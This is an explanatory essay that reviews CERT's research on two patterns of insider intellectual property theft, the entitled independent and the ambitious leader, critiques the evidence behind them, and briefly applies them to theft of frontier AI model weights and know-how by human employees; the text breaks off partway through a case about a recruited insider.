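# Two patterns of insider intellectual property theft, the entitled independent and the ambitious leader, and what they imply for frontier AI models

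## What are the two patterns, and where do they come from?

Insider theft of intellectual property occurs when someone trusted with access to an organisation's confidential or proprietary information takes it. The insider may be a current or former employee, contractor or business partner. Much of the research comes from CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Its researchers collected cases tried in US courts and found two recurring patterns, which they called the entitled independent and the ambitious leader. The entitled independent is an insider who acts mainly alone and takes information to a new job or their own side business. The ambitious leader is a person, inside or outside the organisation, who recruits insiders to steal information for some larger purpose, such as supporting a rival company or a foreign beneficiary.

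Two cases in InformIT's excerpt from *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats* illustrate the patterns. In the first, a researcher resigned and started a new job, and his former employer then noticed that he had downloaded a large number of proprietary documents before he left. Police arrested him before he could move the material, worth $400 million, to his new employer's network. He looks like an entitled independent. In the second, an engineer and an accomplice stole trade secrets from four high-tech companies where they had worked, intending to use them in their own foreign-funded company. The engineer's scheme fits the ambitious leader pattern because it involved a partner, a new business and foreign money.

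### What CERT counts as theft

*A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) defines the thief as a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who intentionally exceeds or misuses authorised access to steal an organisation's confidential or proprietary information. This excludes accidents such as losing a laptop or sending a file to the wrong address. CERT has since widened its general definition of insider threat to include accidents (Osterritter, 2022, *Understanding Insider Risk*), but the two patterns describe only deliberate theft.

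CERT treats three other insider crimes separately: sabotage, fraud and national security espionage. The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threat Overview* (2017) defines sabotage as using information technology to harm a particular organisation or person, for instance by deleting data or bringing down systems. It defines fraud as changing an organisation's data without authorisation for personal gain, or stealing information, such as credit card numbers, that leads to fraud. It defines national security espionage as passing US national defence information to a foreign government or faction, with intent or reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

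CERT counts industrial espionage as intellectual property theft when an insider takes part. This includes an engineer who gives his company's designs to a foreign firm, but not an intelligence analyst who hands over defence secrets. The line between intellectual property theft and fraud is less clear. In its 2017 count, the Software Engineering Institute had 180 cases of intellectual property theft and another 55 that it classed as both theft and fraud.

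### CERT and the MERIT project

The US Department of Defense set up CERT in 1988, after the Morris worm disrupted the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. CERT is part of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre that Carnegie Mellon operates. CERT began studying insiders in 2001 with the US Secret Service, and together they examined about 150 incidents in critical infrastructure sectors between 1996 and 2002. Secret Service psychologists studied the behaviour of the people involved, while CERT's staff studied the technical side.

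That study produced many statistics, and CERT then wanted a way to show how they fit together. Band, Cappelli and colleagues (2006) wrote in *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* that organisations needed to understand how policies, technology, psychology and workplace culture affect one another over time, including the harm that sensible-looking measures can do. Dismissing a difficult employee, for example, solves the immediate problem but can leave the organisation worse off if he still has the technical means to attack its systems. In 2005 CyLab, Carnegie Mellon's security research institute, funded MERIT (Management and Education of the Risk of Insider Threat), a project to model these interactions.

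MERIT started with sabotage. CERT's researchers doubted that one model could describe sabotage, fraud and information theft in enough detail to be useful, so they modeled the crimes one at a time.

### From 35 cases to 48

Researchers had to classify insider thefts before they could model them. Cappelli, Moore and colleagues (2009), in *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*, analysed 118 cases of theft and fraud and found that the crimes divided by the insider's intended use of the information, which was not the division they had expected. Some insiders stole information to sell it or altered it for money, while others stole it for a business advantage, such as a new job or a company of their own.

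*Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2009), a workshop paper from June of that year, covers the second class. It describes both patterns under their present names, and each accounts for about half of its 35 cases. The paper leaves out insiders who sold what they took, because their behaviour followed a different course.

The technical note of June 2011 covers a larger set of 48 cases, of which Moore and colleagues classed 27 as entitled independents and 21 as ambitious leaders. They had also dropped the requirement that the theft be for a business advantage, which readmitted some cases where the insider sold the information. In 10% of the leader cases, or about two, the insider sold it to a competing organisation. The 2009 and 2011 figures therefore cover slightly different crimes, and a change in a percentage between them need not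 reflect a change in how people steal.

*The CERT Guide to Insider Threats*, which Addison-Wesley published in January 2012, brought the work to a general readership of managers and security staff. The researchers had found one distinct pattern in almost every sabotage case but could not do the same for theft. The InformIT excerpt instead describes "two overlapping models" of theft, with the cases divided about equally between them. They overlap because the ambitious leader model includes most of the entitled independent model and adds planning, deception and recruitment.

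The researchers had also assumed that insiders stole intellectual property for money. They report in the Guide that they were very wrong, since few of the thieves meant to sell it. Later figures are less clear-cut. By 2017, the Software Engineering Institute had tallied motives for 155 incidents, allowing more than one per incident, and listed financial gain in 67 and competitive business advantage in 69. Both findings can be true, because financial gain is broader than selling stolen files and might include getting a better-paid job.

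For the 2009 paper and the 2011 note alike, the researchers chose cases by the same three criteria:

- the crime took place in the United States;
- a United States court prosecuted the person responsible;
- there was enough information, of good enough quality, to understand what had happened.

Moore and colleagues found the cases in public reporting and drew on court records and press coverage. Their criteria exclude thefts that nobody noticed or that companies handled privately, and they warn that nobody can generalise from their findings with any confidence.

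The researchers used their judgement to divide the cases into two patterns. They reached this division "only through extensive group discussion" among psychologists and information security specialists. They thought it made the best sense of the cases, but they allowed that other views were possible and invited other researchers to look for them.

### Who the insiders were and what they took

An appendix to the 2011 note profiles the thieves, and most rows compare their figures with those for all the insider crimes in CERT's collection. The comparison is more informative than the raw percentages because it shows how this kind of theft differs from insider crime in general.

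| | Intellectual property theft | All insider crimes in CERT's collection |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 92% | 78% |
| Held a technical position | 56% | 48% |
| Current employee at the time | 75% | 74% |
| Had authorised access to the target at the time | almost 75% | 31% |
| Used privileged access to commit the crime | none | 8% |
| Acted during working hours, where known | 78% | 26% |
| Acted within a month of leaving | 56% | 9% |
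| Worked with at least one other insider | about 19% | 24% |
| Discovered by a non-technical employee, where known | 72% | 11% |

The typical thief thus stole at work, during office hours, from files he was authorised to open. This makes the theft hard to spot, because it looks like ordinary work until the information leaves the organisation. At the time of the theft, 65% of the thieves had already accepted a job elsewhere or started a competing company. The InformIT excerpt describes them as mostly scientists, engineers, programmers and salespeople. The Software Engineering Institute adds that they had typically been with the organisation for five years or more.

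None of the 48 cases involved privileged access, the wide technical access that organisations give to system and database administrators. CERT's collection contained no case of a system administrator stealing intellectual property, though it had a few involving other IT staff. The Guide cautions that the collection includes only people who were caught, so administrators may be stealing without anyone noticing. Administrators are, however, prominent among insiders who commit sabotage.

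The row on accomplices shows that about 19% of the 48 cases, or nine, involved help from a fellow insider. There were 21 ambitious leader cases, so in more than half of them the thief had no such help. These cases still fit the pattern because Moore and colleagues use "leader" broadly. The leader can be an outsider who recruits one employee, and even an insider's wish to help a foreign government or company counts as an implicit form of recruitment.

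The insiders took software or source code in 31% of the cases and product information, such as designs and formulas, also in 31%. They took business plans and other strategic documents in 17%, customer lists and data in 15%, and physical property in 10%. The 2009 paper classed designs and formulas as trade secrets, which it found in 63% of 35 cases, or about 22. The equivalent figure in 2011 is about 15 cases out of a larger set, which suggests that the researchers changed how they sorted the material. The figures show that technical information was the main target, but they probably don't support much finer comparisons.

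By the time of the Guide, the average actual loss in CERT's theft cases was around $13.5 million, but the median was $337,000, so a handful of very expensive thefts accounted for most of the total.

### How to read the diagrams

CERT presents both patterns as system dynamics models, which are diagrams of causes and feedback loops that show how a situation develops over time. Each label on a diagram names something that can rise or fall. The method encourages researchers to include factors that are hard to measure, such as loyalty or dissatisfaction, because leaving them out amounts to assuming that they have no effect.

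An arrow runs from a cause to what it influences. In the 2011 note, a solid arrow means that the two move in the same direction, and a dashed arrow means that they move in opposite directions. Band and colleagues say more precisely that, all else equal, a rise in the cause raises the effect above what it would otherwise have been in the first case, and lowers it below that level in the second.

A thermostat is a simple example. When the room gets warmer, the thermostat reduces the heating, so a dashed arrow runs from "room temperature" to "heating". More heating makes the room warmer, so a solid arrow runs back. A rise in temperature therefore reduces the heating, which brings the temperature back down. A loop that undoes the change that started it is called a balancing loop, and CERT marks it with a B and a number.

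A flu epidemic, by contrast, is a reinforcing loop, which CERT marks with an R. More infected people cause more new infections, which add to the number of infected people, and both arrows are solid. A reinforcing loop pushes a quantity further in the direction it is already moving, so it can also speed up a decline, as when an epidemic dies out. On a larger diagram, a loop is balancing if it has an odd number of dashed arrows and reinforcing if it has an even number or none.

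In the theft models, the reinforcing loops mostly describe escalation, such as an employee's growing sense that the work belongs to him, and the balancing loops describe restraint, such as the fear of getting caught. The diagrams cannot predict who will steal or when, but Band and colleagues claim that models of this type help with questions like whether a bank will lose less to fraud if it checks the background of every new employee.

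### Model weights and know-how

CERT's researchers did this work before today's AI companies had much to steal, and the profile has no entry for AI models. At a company that builds frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, the two kinds of property that matter most are model weights and know-how. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who steals only the weights can run the model, given suitable software and hardware, but may be unable to build its successor. Know-how includes the code, the training methods, the designs for the computing infrastructure, and the experience of people who have built models before. Someone who steals only know-how still needs the computing power to train a model.

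Both fit CERT's idea of intellectual property, and the two patterns may also apply to AI companies. These companies employ the kinds of people in the profile, mainly scientists, engineers and programmers, and their code and designs resemble what those people most often took. A researcher who leaves for a rival laboratory with files from his own project is much like an entitled independent. A company or government that cannot build a frontier model has an obvious reason to recruit someone who works on one.

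Model weights are harder to fit to these patterns. The closest match in the CERT cases is finished software, which one entitled independent copied from his employer and put on the market. But a frontier model is the work of a large organisation, and it is unclear whether any one employee would come to see the weights as his own or could get at them without help. If he needs help, the planning and recruitment give his employer more chances to find out in time than if he acts alone, when there may be little to notice before the files are gone.

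## How does an entitled independent come to take the work?

In CERT's account, an entitled independent usually starts as a keen employee. He puts time into his group's work and comes to feel that the results belong to him. Then his employer disappoints him, or a competitor offers him a job, and he takes the work with him when he leaves. Moore and colleagues drew this as a system dynamics model with three reinforcing loops (R1, R2 and R3) and one balancing loop (B1).

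They also counted how many of the thieves showed each feature. The table compares their 2011 note, which covers 27 entitled independents, with the 2009 paper by Moore and colleagues, which covers about 18. An IP agreement is a signed contract stating that the employer owns the work and information an employee produces or handles.

| Entitled independents who | 2009 paper | 2011 note |
|---|---|---|
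| expressed dissatisfaction | 39% | 33% |
| stole within their area of responsibility | almost all | 74% |
| had helped to develop what they took | about half | 37% |
| had signed an IP agreement | 44% | 41% |
| had done either of these last two things | nearly 75% | 60% |
| took material with no specific plan for it | 44% | 37% |
| used explicit deception | less than a quarter | 22% |
| stole within a month of resigning | 56% | 52% |

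A single case changes a figure by nearly four percentage points in the 2011 column and by more than five in the 2009 column, so the smaller differences mean very little.

### From contribution to ownership

Loop R1 concerns the whole group's work. An employee joins wanting to contribute and spends time creating information or products, until he has made a tangible contribution. Moore and colleagues write that the entitled independent, unlike his coworkers, is predisposed to feel entitled, and that this leads him to think he has a right to what the whole group has made. Because the loop is reinforcing, the feeling must also lead him to invest more in the work, which gives him more to feel entitled to.

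Loop R2 concerns an employee's sense that he owns a particular product. He may come to feel this way if he concentrates on a single piece of software, or on a list of customer contacts he has built himself. This sense of ownership is narrower than entitlement, since a programmer can think of one application as his own without believing that he deserves anything else the company makes. In the model, though, it adds to his sense of entitlement, particularly if he thinks his part in the product was especially important.

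An employer needn't worry about any of this at first, since people who feel that the work is theirs often work hard at it. Good management can even strengthen the loops. One of the CERT researchers met an employee, at significant risk of becoming an insider threat, whose company had told him that his efforts had saved it "millions of dollars". Most people would take that as thanks, but someone already inclined to feel entitled might take it as proof that the company owed him far more than his salary. Moore and colleagues say that the compliment unintentionally reinforced his entitlement, but they do not say whether he went on to steal anything. His case illustrates how praise could have this effect, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

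The predisposition matters because it distinguishes the thief from a colleague who did just as much and takes nothing. CERT's papers don't measure it. *Behavioral Risk Indicators of Malicious Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, by the psychologists Shaw and Stock, describes it in more detail, but Shaw also co-wrote the CERT papers, so the review is not an independent check. It lists entitlement, lack of empathy and insensitivity to consequences among the traits that people at risk already have when they join. Shaw and Stock acknowledge that nobody has done a controlled study of what proportion of people with such traits go on to steal. Until someone does, researchers risk inferring the predisposition from the theft and then using it to explain the theft.

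In a few cases the thief's behaviour suggests an extreme sense of entitlement. One insider copied his employer's critical software and put it on the market, and later wrote a long manuscript detailing his innocence and declaring that everyone at the trial had lied. He might have written the same thing even if he knew he was guilty.

### Disappointment and the job offer

Nine of the 27 insiders had expressed dissatisfaction with their job or employer, typically because the employer had refused them something, such as a raise, better benefits, a promotion or a transfer to another location. The threat of layoffs also caused dissatisfaction. In the model, dissatisfaction weakens the employee's loyalty and desire to contribute, and often prompts him to look for another job. One insider who was refused a raise stole the company's client database and threatened, as he left, to put the company out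 of business.

In this part of the diagram, the desire to contribute starts R1, which implies that a disappointed employee will contribute less and therefore come to feel less entitled. That seems wrong, because someone who has spent three years building a product doesn't stop thinking of it as his when he loses interest in the job. Moore and colleagues presumably mean a feeling that builds up over time and outlasts the enthusiasm that produced it, but arrows of this kind don't show whether a feeling accumulates or can vanish in a week.

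The researchers found no sign that the other 18 thieves had expressed dissatisfaction. Some may have complained only at home, which court records and press reports would not show. Still, dissatisfaction is clearly not a requirement. Shaw and Stock rename this type of insider the "Entitled Disgruntled Thief", which makes disgruntlement part of the definition even though it appeared in only a third of the cases.

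CERT's later figures for disgruntlement are much lower. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) covers about 1,100 people who committed fraud, sabotage, intellectual property theft or misuse. Only 51, or 4.6%, showed signs of disgruntlement, and 34 of those were saboteurs. That leaves 17 for all the other crimes, whereas the 2011 note found dissatisfaction in about 11 of its 48 thefts. The researchers on the smaller study probably looked harder or counted milder complaints. The low figure therefore doesn't refute the earlier one, but it suggests that the rate depends heavily on what researchers count as dissatisfaction.

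The next step in the model is a precipitating event, such as a proposal from a competitor. Once an employee has an offer and plans to leave, he has an obvious use for the files, and his desire to take them grows. His dissatisfaction and sense of entitlement increase that desire further. A third of the entitled independents used the information to get a new job or help a new employer.

Entitled independents usually steal soon after deciding to. Fourteen of the 27 stole information within a month of resigning, which is why it makes sense to review what departing staff have copied. Nine had planned the theft more than a month before they left, but only about five had started stealing that early.

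Ten of the 27 took the material just in case they ever needed it. A plan to join a competitor doesn't explain these thefts well, because the thief had no particular use in mind. Entitlement explains them better, since a person who thinks of the files as his own may keep them as he would keep his old notebooks. But someone who feels no ownership might also take them, because copying is easy and he can't be sure what will be useful later.

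CERT's figure for these cases has also varied. The 2009 paper introduces the entitled independent by saying that 80% had no specific plans to use the information, but gives the share as 44% on the next page. The 2011 note omits the 80% figure and gives 37%.

### Fear and deception

In loop B1, the employee's fear of getting caught restrains him, because he knows a theft gives the organisation a chance to notice something. Deception weakens this restraint through loop R3. If he lies successfully about what he is doing, he has less to fear, so his desire to steal grows and he has more reason to lie again.

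One insider told his manager when he resigned that he had no other job lined up, although he had already told a coworker about his new position at a competitor. The lie made the theft harder to anticipate, as he intended, but the company would have had a warning before he left if the manager and the coworker had compared notes.

Only six of the 27 used explicit deception of this kind, even though 11 had signed IP agreements. Moore and colleagues think this suggests a strong sense of entitlement, because a person who believes the work is his sees no reason to hide that he is taking it. They add that such people tend to overestimate their own abilities and underestimate other people's, which would also make them less afraid.

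That is plausible, but there are more ordinary explanations. In the 2009 cases, 67% of the entitled independents had authorised access to everything they stole, so they needed no cover story. Shaw and Stock suggest that the IP agreements may have carried no significant penalties, or that the employees didn't expect the company to enforce them. An employee who expects no consequences has little reason to be careful, whether or not he feels entitled.

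Every case ended in prosecution, so the sample excludes employees who thought about taking files but lost their nerve, and it can't show how strong the restraint normally is. Thieves who take no precautions are presumably easier to catch, so the lack of fear that Moore and colleagues describe may partly result from how they found their cases.

### From contribution to theft in particular cases

CERT's published accounts of individual thieves are only a sentence or two long. One describes an employee who had helped to develop a product. After the organisation dismissed him, he broke into its office to find out whether it had made more progress on the product. The account mentions no job offer and no plan to sell or use what he found. This is the sort of behaviour we would expect if R2 describes something real, because he still cared about the product after he had lost any right to see it.

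Two cases from Shaw and Stock's own investigations show more of the steps. One man had worked on data describing his firm's financial processes and clients. He was prone to angry, impulsive acts, blamed others for his problems, and was in debt from overspending. The firm gave him a poor review, put him on probation and then dismissed him. He felt betrayed by his colleagues and supervisors, and he took the data to a new job. He also destroyed the firm's copies, using remote access that it had not cut off. The firm later won a civil injunction that barred him from keeping or using the material. The destruction is sabotage by CERT's definition, and the entitled independent model does not account for it.

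The other man took critical programming information to his new employer. Shaw and Stock thought he felt entitled and had difficulty accepting criticism. His marriage was breaking up. He thought his performance review was unfair, had trouble arranging a transfer, and bypassed his supervisors to go to the chief executive. He started arriving late and missing meetings. Before he left, he downloaded sensitive material while he was supposedly on holiday, and he lied about when he was leaving and where he was going, which is roughly what we would expect from loop R3.

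In this second case, the man's complaints escalated steadily, but his managers still didn't realize how unhappy he was. We shouldn't expect this much warning from most entitled independents, because two thirds of those in CERT's cases had expressed no dissatisfaction. Shaw and Stock also chose these two men to illustrate their own theory, so it is unsurprising that both cases fit it well.

### How CERT measured entitlement

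Everything so far depends on the claim that these insiders felt entitled to what they took. Moore and colleagues concede that entitlement is hard to quantify without interviewing the thieves as a group. In 2009 they relied partly on feedback from "a small sample of subjects", and in 2011 on interviews in "a number of cases". Neither paper gives the number of people interviewed or reports what they were asked.

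The main support is therefore indirect. In 2011, 60% of the entitled independents (about 16 of 27) had either helped to develop the information they stole or signed an IP agreement covering it. About ten had helped to develop it and about 11 had signed an agreement, so roughly five had done both, five had only helped with development, and six, more than a third of the 16, had only signed.

A signature is weak evidence of entitlement. The contract states that the employer owns the work, so an employee who signed it had at least received notice that the work wasn't his. He may have taken it anyway because he felt his moral claim outweighed the contract, which is what the CERT researchers have in mind. He may equally have known it wasn't his and not cared, or have forgotten a form he signed on his first day. Also, if a company made every new employee sign an IP agreement, every employee who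 later stole from it would count as evidence of entitlement, whatever he felt.

Having helped to develop the information is better evidence of entitlement, but still weak. Twenty of the 27 stole within their own area of responsibility, where they could open and understand the material and where it was likely to be most useful to them in a similar job. People who had worked on a product would therefore tend to have both the opportunity and a practical reason to steal it, whether or not they felt they owned it. The CERT papers also have no comparison group of honest employees, many of whom had presumably helped to develop things too. The share who had helped to develop what they took was higher among the ambitious leader cases, at 62%, so it is unclear how far entitlement separates the two patterns.

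The claim has also grown stronger with repetition. In the fairly careful 2009 summary, half of the insiders felt entitled because they had helped develop the information, whether or not they had signed an agreement. By 2011, the claim was that "well over half" felt entitled because they had participated directly, even though they had signed an agreement. But only 37% had participated at all, and only about five people fit the whole description.

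Shaw and Stock report that about 60% had helped to develop the information and that these same people had signed agreements, but CERT had joined the two conditions with "or". They also say that the "vast majority" of thieves had signed, although the figure in the 2011 note is 44% across both patterns. Their review therefore makes the evidence for entitlement look much stronger than it is.

Some of these people very probably felt that the work was theirs, but we can't tell from the cases what share of them did, or whether the feeling led to the theft. To find out, researchers would need to ask departing employees, including those who took nothing, who they think owns their work.

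### What psychological research adds

A 2009 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, came closer to doing this. According to Shaw and Stock, it found that 59% of employees who left or were asked to leave took proprietary data. One of the leading justifications they gave was "I was instrumental in creating this information", which is almost exactly the belief in loop R2.

Their other leading justifications had nothing to do with authorship. They said that everyone else was doing it, that the information might be useful in future, that the company couldn't trace it back to them, and that the company didn't deserve to keep it. Taking information because it might be useful fits the thefts "just in case", and the belief that the company couldn't trace it suggests that they had little fear of getting caught. People gave all five justifications after taking the data. A person can take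 files to help him in his next job and only afterwards decide that he had a right to them. Of those who took data, 67% said they did so to help them get a new job or perform in it.

In the survey, 61% of employees with a negative attitude to their company took data, compared with 26% of those with a favourable attitude. Resentment was therefore associated with taking data, as the model would predict, but about a quarter of the contented employees also took some.

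Psychologists have studied workplace misconduct in general much more than theft of this kind. Moore and colleagues cite a 2002 review by Jesús Salgado, which found that conscientiousness and agreeableness predict how likely people are to break workplace norms. They also cite studies that link such behaviour to stress and to whether employees see themselves as insiders in the organisation. Shaw and Stock cite research that connects theft and sabotage with a sense of injustice. That research supports the part of the model that runs from a refused request to weaker loyalty. It gives much less support to R1 and R2, because employees can feel that their employer has treated them unfairly without feeling that they own anything.

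Stock's own theory, Pathological Organizational Affective Attachment, deals with ownership more directly. It groups the causes of theft into the employee's character, his life outside work, his workplace, and his relationship to the thing he steals. The last group includes the belief that the company owes him personal access to the material because of what he contributed. It also includes routine access and lax security, so the theory allows for opportunity as well as ownership. The theory also implies that an employer may not need to address every cause to lower the risk. If an employee's main grievance is a sense of injustice, addressing that may be enough.

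Shaw and Stock also try to explain what leads an employee to act. They argue that many people brood about taking data or getting even and never do it. A few get tired of thinking about it and decide to act, often just after a professional setback or when somebody asks them to. This would explain why some thefts look spontaneous when the person had been considering them for a long time. It also means that a job offer might prompt someone to act on an intention they already had, instead of creating the intention as in CERT's model. Shaw and Stock say that controlled research has not yet identified observable differences between people who only think about stealing and people who do it.

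## How does an ambitious leader organise a theft?

An ambitious leader typically relies on other people to carry out a theft. He may be a manager who takes his staff and their documents to a competitor, or an outsider who persuades an employee to send him files. Moore and colleagues built their model of this pattern on their model of the entitled independent. They kept its loops for entitlement, ownership, deception and fear of getting caught (R1, R2, R3 and B1) and added two more. In B2, planning a theft gives the employer more chances to notice it, while in R4, planning makes the people involved less likely to back out.

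The table compares the 21 leader cases with the 27 entitled independents in the 2011 note. The figures describe the insider at the centre of each case, who may be the leader or someone an outside leader recruited, so the figures for "leaders" include some followers. One case changes a figure in the leader column by nearly five percentage points.

| Insiders who | Ambitious leader cases | Entitled independent cases |
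|---|---|---|
| expressed dissatisfaction | 10% | 33% |
| planned the theft more than a month before leaving | 71% | 33% |
| started stealing more than a month before leaving | 43% | 19% |
| stole within a month of resigning | 62% | 52% |
| used explicit deception | 43% | 22% |
| stole within their area of responsibility | 86% | 74% |
| had helped to develop what they took | 62% | 37% |
| had signed an IP agreement | 48% | 41% |

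### A promised reward

Only two of the 21 insiders had expressed dissatisfaction. Moore and colleagues conclude that a leader's promise of greater rewards motivated these insiders instead, and they describe the start of the ambitious leader model as the entitled independent model without dissatisfaction. But their full diagram still includes dissatisfaction and the refused request that causes it, and it has no label for a promised reward. The closest element is the precipitating event, such as a competitor's proposal, which was already in the entitled independent model.

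Promises also explain why the recruits take part better than they explain why the leader starts. A leader who is himself an employee makes the promises, so he must have had another motive. Moore and colleagues suggest ambition, along with the same sense of ownership they attribute to the entitled independent.

Moore and colleagues also hypothesise that entitled independents are more likely than ambitious leaders to steal from their own area and to have worked on the material they take. But in their own figures, both were more common in the leader cases. By CERT's reasoning, entitlement should therefore matter at least as much for ambitious leaders as for entitled independents.

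### What the insiders wanted the information for

Eleven of the 21 insiders (52%) had specific plans to develop a competing product or to use the information to win clients away from their employer. Eight (38%) were working with a competing organisation to help a new employer. The other two (10%) sold the information.

The first two purposes are close to those of the entitled independent. The leader has a definite plan and involves other people, but the two patterns can be hard to tell apart. In one case in InformIT's excerpt, an employee copied trade secrets worth $40 million and used them in a side business she had started with her husband. She might be an entitled independent with a family business, or she and her husband might have planned the theft together.

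Selling may be more common than CERT's cases suggest. *The prince of insiders* (Whitty, Ruddy and colleagues, 2024) examines 86 cases from court documents, most of them from 2004 to 2018, and describes insiders who worked hard to find buyers. Some travelled abroad several times to do so, and some sold the material in portions or to more than one buyer. However, the study defines intellectual property theft more broadly than CERT does. It includes a medical facility employee who stole service members' personal details so that his accomplices could redirect the members' money, which CERT would probably class as fraud.

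An insider who steals to compete eventually has to show customers the result, and some of them may also be his former employer's customers. One man in CERT's cases took the source code for a product his old company was still marketing. He demonstrated a slightly modified version at a trade show, where former coworkers saw it and alerted the authorities.

### Planning and the risk of exposure

CERT found three main kinds of planning besides recruitment. Nine of the 21 insiders (43%) created a new business, nine (43%) coordinated with a competing organisation, and eight (38%) collected information in advance. These plans roughly follow from the insiders' purposes, since an insider who wants to sell a competing product often needs a company to sell it, and one who wants to help a new employer has to be in touch with that employer.

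Fifteen of the 21 (71%) planned the theft a month or more before they left, and nine (43%) had also started stealing by then. One insider planned with a competitor abroad and passed it documents for almost two years before she resigned. Thirteen insiders stole something in their final month, so at least one stole both before and during that month.

In loop B2, this planning exposes the insider to discovery. If he registers a company, meets a competitor or asks colleagues to join him, his employer could notice before any information leaves. The more he plans, the greater this risk becomes, and his growing fear weakens his desire to steal, so he plans less. The loop is therefore balancing, like B1, but it takes effect earlier because in B1 the risk comes from the theft itself.

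Moore and colleagues report behavioural or technical warning signs in all 21 cases. Over several years, one insider made suspicious trips abroad and connected to company systems remotely while claiming medical leave. But the researchers knew how each case had ended, and a trip that looks suspicious after a theft may have looked ordinary at the time.

Leaders can reduce their fear by deceiving their employer, as in loop R3. The researchers describe this loop as "twice as strong" for ambitious leaders because 43% of them used deception, compared with 22% of entitled independents. Those percentages measure how many people lied, but the strength of the loop ought to mean how much a lie reduced someone's fear and how much more he wanted to steal as a result. In 2009, when the leaders' figure was 34%, the same researchers called the loop only slightly stronger.

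Only a few ambitious leaders had signed an IP agreement and not lied. Moore and colleagues suggest that employers who publicise their concern about theft make insiders more likely to hide it, and that employers can then look for the lies as another sign of theft. A simpler explanation is that an agreement gives the employer a reason to ask questions. One insider lied when his company asked whether he had returned all its information and software, as his agreement required, and he later used the software in a competing product. The company might not have asked without the agreement. The pattern doesn't extend to entitled independents, at least five of whom signed an agreement and didn't lie.

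### Why divided access leads to recruitment

In 11 of the 21 leader cases (52%), the lead insider was authorised to access only part of the information he wanted. Suppose a company lets its hardware engineers open one half of a design and its software engineers the other. A hardware engineer who wants the whole design must either get wider access himself or find a software engineer who will help. CERT calls dividing access in this way, so that no one person can reach everything of value, segregation of privilege. Moore and colleagues argue that the further an organisation takes this, the more planning, participation and coordination a theft needs. Recruitment feeds into B2 because every new recruit is another person who might talk or make a mistake.

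An insider can be responsible for a product without having permission to open every file about it. Eighteen of the 21 insiders stole within their area of responsibility, and at least eight of them lacked authorisation for some of what they wanted.

The need to recruit is clearest when the person planning a theft has already left the organisation and has no access. In an example from InformIT's excerpt, an organisation noticed that a contractor was sending proprietary information to a personal account, and found that he was working with a former employee to start a competing business. A court sentenced the contractor to 26 years in prison and fined him $850,000. The excerpt doesn't identify who led the scheme, but the former employee plainly needed someone who still had access.

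Moore and colleagues call recruiting other insiders "the primary means" by which leaders gain more access, but the wording in their 2009 paper, "a primary means", fits the figures better. Across all 48 thefts, only nine insiders colluded with another insider. Even if all nine were lead insiders who lacked access, at least two of the 11 leaders in that position must have got what they needed some other way or done without it. The woman who passed documents to a foreign competitor, for example, didn't need an accomplice to seek more access. A few weeks before she left the country, she asked her supervisor to put her on a special project that would let her see more sensitive material.

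Outsiders had actively recruited 12 of the 48 insiders. These 12 and the nine who colluded could account for all 21 leader cases only if no one is in both groups, and the researchers don't report the overlap.

The order of events also varies more than in CERT's diagram, where an insider plans to join a competitor and then seeks the access he needs. In the cases Whitty and colleagues studied, unauthorised access came directly after an approach to a competitor or possible sponsor six times, and directly before one four times. These numbers are small, but some insiders seem to get the material first and look for a partner afterwards.

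### A department that resigned together

The head of the public finance department at a securities firm organised his employees to collect documents to take to a competitor. Over one weekend, he sent his own resignation letter and one for each recruit to the head of the sales department. The whole group started work at the competitor the following week.

The leader in this case offered his recruits jobs with people they already knew. He was also their manager, so a request from him to collect documents would have been normal, although CERT's brief account doesn't include what he told his staff or whether any of them objected.

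The timing gave the firm very little opportunity to act. When one employee resigns and works out his notice, his employer can check what he has been copying and ask where he is going. Here the firm learned of all the departures over a weekend, after the group had already collected the documents. If one recruit had resigned a month earlier, the firm might have started asking questions, so the leader had to keep everyone quiet until he was ready. B2 treats this kind of coordination as a risk, though the risk apparently didn't stop him.

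As head of the department, he could probably open most of its documents himself, so divided access doesn't obviously explain why he recruited anyone. He may have wanted help collecting the documents, or the competitor may have wanted a working team with its own clients and experience. Teams often change employers together legally, and if these people had left the documents behind, there might have been no crime. A leader who already has all the access he needs can therefore still have good reasons to recruit.

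### Why recruits find it hard to withdraw

In loop R4, insiders become more committed to the competitor or side business as they put time and effort into a plan, so they keep planning and are less likely to withdraw. Moore and colleagues base this on the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because one has already invested in it. A person who has spent six months preparing to launch a company may go ahead even after the original reasons no longer apply.

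They cite a 1989 *Science* article by Barry Staw and Jerry Ross on how people behave in escalating situations, and a 1998 conference paper by Anjali Sastry on self-reinforcing patterns in organisations. They think the psychological evidence for the effect is strong but concede that they can't be sure whether it operated in their cases. They did not measure how much time each insider had invested or whether he became less willing to withdraw as the plan went on. As with loop B1, prosecuted cases can't show how strong the effect is, because they exclude anyone who withdrew in time.

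The researchers give two other reasons why a recruit might stay. Other people, particularly the leader, are depending on him. Also, once he has taken part, he faces the same penalties as a leader inside the organisation, and a leader outside it could blackmail him. The 2009 paper didn't mention blackmail, and the 2011 note gives no case of it.

Someone who continues with a plan because his colleagues would lose their new jobs, or because an outsider might report him, is thinking about consequences that he could still avoid. These are not sunk costs, which he can't recover, such as the six months he has already spent on the plan. Research on sunk costs supports the idea that people continue because of what they have already spent, but it provides little evidence about people who continue in order to avoid future consequences.

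B2 and R4 also oppose each other, since planning makes an insider both more afraid and more committed. The diagram has no numbers to show which effect is stronger. Fear seems more likely to outweigh commitment early on, when he has invested little and few people know what he intends.

CERT's main example of R4 is a woman who was looking for a new job and met a man online who falsely claimed to own a competing business. At first she was reluctant to send him proprietary information, but as their friendship grew and he kept asking, she sent him more and more.

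CERT doesn't name either of them, but the details closely match a federal prosecution in Maine. According to Dilworth, a federal prosecutor there, Caryn Camp was unhappy in her job at IDEXX Laboratories, which makes veterinary diagnostic products. In January 1998 she emailed her résumé to Wyoming DNAVaccine. Its chief scientific officer, Stephen Martin, replied enthusiastically, and they began writing to each other regularly. Much of their early correspondence was about everyday life in Maine and on the west coast. Later he started asking about IDEXX's manufacturing methods and customers.

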